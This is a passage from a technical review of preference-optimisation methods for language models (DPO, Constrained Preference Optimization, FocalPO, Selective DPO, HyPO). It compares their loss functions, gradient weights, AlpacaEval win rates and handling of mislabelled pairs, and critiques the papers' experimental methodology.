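Sensitivity to λ is another reason for caution. The length-controlled win rate was 26.3% at λ = 0.15 and 32.6% at 0.20, then stayed between 30.9% and 34.0% up to 0.40. A slightly larger margin shouldn't produce a sudden 6-point gain and then a plateau, so part of the jump may come from differences between runs. Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.25, which scored best in this sweep.

Even if Constrained Preference Optimization reliably beat DPO, we would learn little about pessimistic pairs, because its margin, unlike E-CPOC's, does not depend on the sign of Δref. The clipped baseline is the closest thing Yang and colleagues have to a training result for E-CPOC.

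### Making the reference worse on purpose

In a more targeted experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the quality of the reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference data, which raised the share of pessimistic pairs to 53%, 57% and 60% respectively. They then trained on the remaining pairs, using the fine-tuned model as both the reference and the starting point.

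| Data used to damage the reference | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Constrained Preference Optimization is 8 to 12 points ahead throughout. Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of training pairs with a policy margin between Δref and zero. This share rose at first under both losses, then fell quickly under Constrained Preference Optimization, while under DPO many pairs stayed in that range.

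The theory of the weakened gradient predicts that pattern. But the policy also started from the damaged model, so training had to undo the damage, and any loss that moved the policy further from its starting point might have done better. A DPO run with a smaller β or a higher learning rate would have tested this. So would a run in which the policy started from the undamaged model and only the reference was damaged.

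Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger corruption makes DPO worse. The scores support this only weakly, because DPO did slightly better at 40% than at 30%, and the larger portions left fewer pairs for training.

### Penalising the greedy response

Sun keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty on the reference model's greedy answer while the policy ranks the pair wrongly. With this penalty, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. Gemma-2-9B reached 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 74.9% for AlphaDPO, the next best method.

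Sun compared penalty settings by their scores on this same benchmark, which favours the new method. On Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, below SimPO. The Gemma result is more robust, since each of the five best settings beat AlphaDPO by about 2 points or more. The form of the penalty also mattered. Replacing it with token-level unlikelihood, an older way of making a text less probable, gave 41.4% on Llama, no better than plain DPO.

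Sun's results don't show whether it helps to restrict the penalty to wrongly ranked pairs. A penalty proportional to the size of the ranking error scored 46.4%, and one of constant strength scored 45.2%, but both switch off once the policy prefers the chosen response. Sun reports no run in which the penalty applies to every pair. Discouraging the model's usual answer might improve its win rate whether or not the ranking is wrong. Sun evaluated the models only on AlpacaEval, so the effect on mathematics or factual accuracy is unknown.

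### FocalPO: less weight on misranked pairs

All of these methods try to correct more of the model's wrong rankings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, instead argue for spending less effort on these, because Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects them, and for concentrating on pairs that the model can already rank correctly.

Their loss is built on p = σ(β(Δθ − Δref)), the probability that DPO's implicit reward assigns to the observed label. DPO's loss is −log p, and FocalPO multiplies it by a small power of p:

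−pᵏ log p

In their experiments k is 0.05 (they write γ for k). Differentiating gives the gradient weight

(1 − p) · pᵏ · (1 + k log p)

The factor 1 − p is the standard DPO weight. The other two factors are close to 1 when p is close to 1 and shrink as p falls, so a pair with a very negative relative margin gets less weight.

FocalPO improved the length-controlled win rate from 20.6% to 22.5% on Mistral-Base and from 48.2% to 54.7% on Llama-3-Instruct. On Arena-Hard it gained about 1 point on each model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, FocalPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate for all four starting models, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. On Llama-3-Base it scored 27.2%, slightly below the 28.8% from clipping alone. So clipping, which is meant to push harder on wrongly ranked pairs, and FocalPO, which is meant to push less hard, both beat DPO in the same experiments.

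FocalPO hardly changes DPO at the settings used, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Mistral-Base at β = 0.01, where FocalPO multiplies DPO's weight by 0.91 for a relative margin of −50, 0.93 for zero and 0.95 for +50. An adaptive optimiser cancels most of their shared reduction, leaving a shift of about 5% between pairs whose relative margins are 100 nats apart. Such a shift seems unlikely to improve a model by several points. On Llama-3-Instruct, Liu, Yu and colleagues searched four learning rates for each method and reported the best result, so some of the gain there may come from this selection.

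They also tested the reverse idea by multiplying DPO's loss by 1 − p, which shifts weight toward misranked pairs, and the resulting model did worse than DPO. "Misranked" here refers to the implicit reward, and therefore to the relative margin, so this result is not direct evidence against HyPO. A pessimistic pair counts as correctly ranked as soon as Δθ exceeds Δref, and from then on the modified loss reduces its weight even faster than DPO does.

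For the pair with Δref = −40, the weights at the tie are:

| Loss | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO multiplied by 1 − p | 0.0006 | 0.28 |
| FocalPO | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.40 |
| HyPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss that was supposed to emphasise wrong rankings thus made premature satisfaction worse, so its poor result is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' account. This loss also changed DPO much more than FocalPO did, so the two runs do not compare equal changes in opposite directions.

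### Why scores from different papers don't compare

FocalPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct is 54.7% in its own paper and 45.1% in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. Other methods' win rates vary even more between papers. Each row of the next table comes from one paper, and all four papers start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and use a version of UltraFeedback.

| Paper | DPO | SimPO | The paper's own method |
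|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% (HyPO, full recipe) |
| Yang and colleagues | 25.1% | 25.9% | 26.6% (Constrained Preference Optimization) |
| Sun | 41.8% | 44.0% | 46.4% (greedy-response penalty) |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 48.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% (FocalPO) |

DPO's score varies far more across papers, from 25% to 48%, than it differs from any new method's score within one paper. Yang and colleagues name the same dataset as Liu, Yu and colleagues. Their training settings and evaluation must differ in ways that matter more than the loss. Every paper also ranks its own method first, and the developers had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines.

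### Leaving out the difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, go further than FocalPO and remove difficult pairs. To measure difficulty, they split the preference data in half, train a model with DPO on each half and compute its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They do this for three random splits, which takes six training runs, and average the losses for each pair. A pair is difficult if training on other pairs does little to raise its margin, or lowers it.

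Models trained with different data and random seeds learnt the same held-out pairs early and the same ones late, so the order of difficulty is stable.

When Gao and colleagues trained four SFT models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback pairs sorted from easy to difficult, quality declined once training reached the difficult pairs. Win rate, as judged by a reward model, dropped by an average of 9.4%. Training on only the easier half worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the sorting.

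Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on Mistral-7B and 24.9% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO. The size of these gains is doubtful because they took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of running DPO themselves, and chose to keep 50% of the data after seeing results on AlpacaEval's prompts. But removing the difficult pairs also gave better results in their internal comparisons, which used three seeds and a learning rate tuned for ordinary DPO.

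They attribute the harm to limited model capacity. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If this trend continues, difficult pairs may do little harm to much larger models.

A difficult pair in this sense need not be pessimistic. A pair with Δref = +40 whose policy margin doesn't move during training has a loss of 0.69, although both the reference and the policy rank it correctly. A pair with Δref = −40 whose margin rises to zero when the model trains on other data has a lower loss, 0.51 at β = 0.01, so it counts as fairly easy.

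Response length may even push pessimism and difficulty in opposite directions. With total log-probabilities, the chosen response tends to be the longer one in pessimistic pairs. If DPO generally makes a model favour longer answers, the chosen response will tend to be the shorter one in difficult pairs. HyPO would then add weight to pairs that favour long answers, while Selective DPO would remove pairs that favour short ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends towards longer responses, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, clipping alone raised the raw win rate by more than the length-controlled win rate. However, the model that Yang and colleagues trained with a clipped reference wrote shorter answers than the one trained with Constrained Preference Optimization. None of these papers reports how response length relates to both the reference margin and difficulty, which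 would be easy to compute.

### When the label is wrong

Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify wrong labels when the reference is right. Suppose the reference prefers the better response by 40 nats. If the label is correct, Δref = +40 and HyPO gives the pair an initial weight of 0.5. If the label is wrong, Δref = −40 and the initial weight at β = 0.1 is 0.98, almost twice as large.

Among similar pairs that a network cannot tell apart, HyPO would start to move the policy in the wrong direction once about 34% of the labels were wrong. The threshold is about 46% at β = 0.01, and 50% for DPO at any β. Yuan and colleagues' experiments at β = 0.01 therefore carried little of this risk. They did not test HyPO with deliberately reversed labels.

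Gao and colleagues tested whether label errors explain their difficult pairs. They sorted the smaller dataset by difficulty, reversed the labels of the hardest 40% and trained again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. The test only rules out the possibility that most of the difficult labels are wrong. If 30% of them were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. They also ran the test on a dataset known for its quality rather than on UltraFeedback, where the drop was larger and some pairs are known to be mislabelled.

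In a second test, on UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that a separate reward model disagreed with. The length-controlled win rate rose by 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama-3, both within the noise. Either few labels were wrong, the reward model was poor at finding them, or such errors do little harm.

They also tried label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with a probability of 0.6. The loss becomes

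−0.6 log σ(z) − 0.4 log σ(−z), with z = β(Δθ − Δref)

and the gradient weight is 0.6 − σ(z). It starts at 0.1 for every pair and reaches zero when z is 0.41, or when the policy margin has risen by 41 nats at β = 0.01. By the time the margin has risen by 20 nats, the weight has halved, whereas DPO's weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45. Label smoothing therefore causes on purpose the fading that HyPO is meant to prevent, and causes it much sooner.

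Yet the smoothed version scored about the same as DPO, with 15.2% against 15.1% on Mistral and 17.7% against 18.2% on Llama-3. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments. If they kept it here, the result is some of the best evidence that fading has little effect on answer quality at that value. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the DPO scores come from another paper and smoothing may have brought a benefit that offset the harm.

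Gao and colleagues mention rDPO, a variant that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) designed for noisy preferences, but leave it out of their comparison.

### The comparison that would decide between them

The methods disagree less about what to do with one kind of pair than about which pairs deserve attention.

| Method | Pairs it singles out | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| HyPO | Δref below zero | gives them more weight |
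| Greedy-response penalty | Δθ below zero | penalises a third response |
| FocalPO | Δθ far below Δref | gives them less weight |
| Selective DPO | high DPO loss after training on other pairs | removes them |

The methods handle a pair with Δref = −40 and Δθ = −20 differently. HyPO gives it extra weight and Sun's penalty applies to it, whereas FocalPO counts it as a success and Selective DPO might well keep it.

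HyPO and Selective DPO could both be right if pessimistic pairs are a mixture. Some have correct labels and margins that rise readily with training, so a stronger push should help. Others have wrong labels or require distinctions that the model cannot make, and pushing harder on them would force it to memorise individual pairs. The best weight would then depend on label quality and model size. It would also depend on β, because clipping changes the weights only slightly when β is 0.01 but drastically when it is 0.1.

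To test this, a developer could divide a dataset into four groups by whether Δref is negative and whether the pair is difficult by Gao and colleagues' measure. They would then raise or lower the weight of one group at a time in separate runs, keeping the reference, β and learning rate the same and matching response lengths between the groups. None of the five papers reports such an experiment. Repeating the runs after reversing a known share of the labels would show the level of label noise above which clipping does more harm than good.
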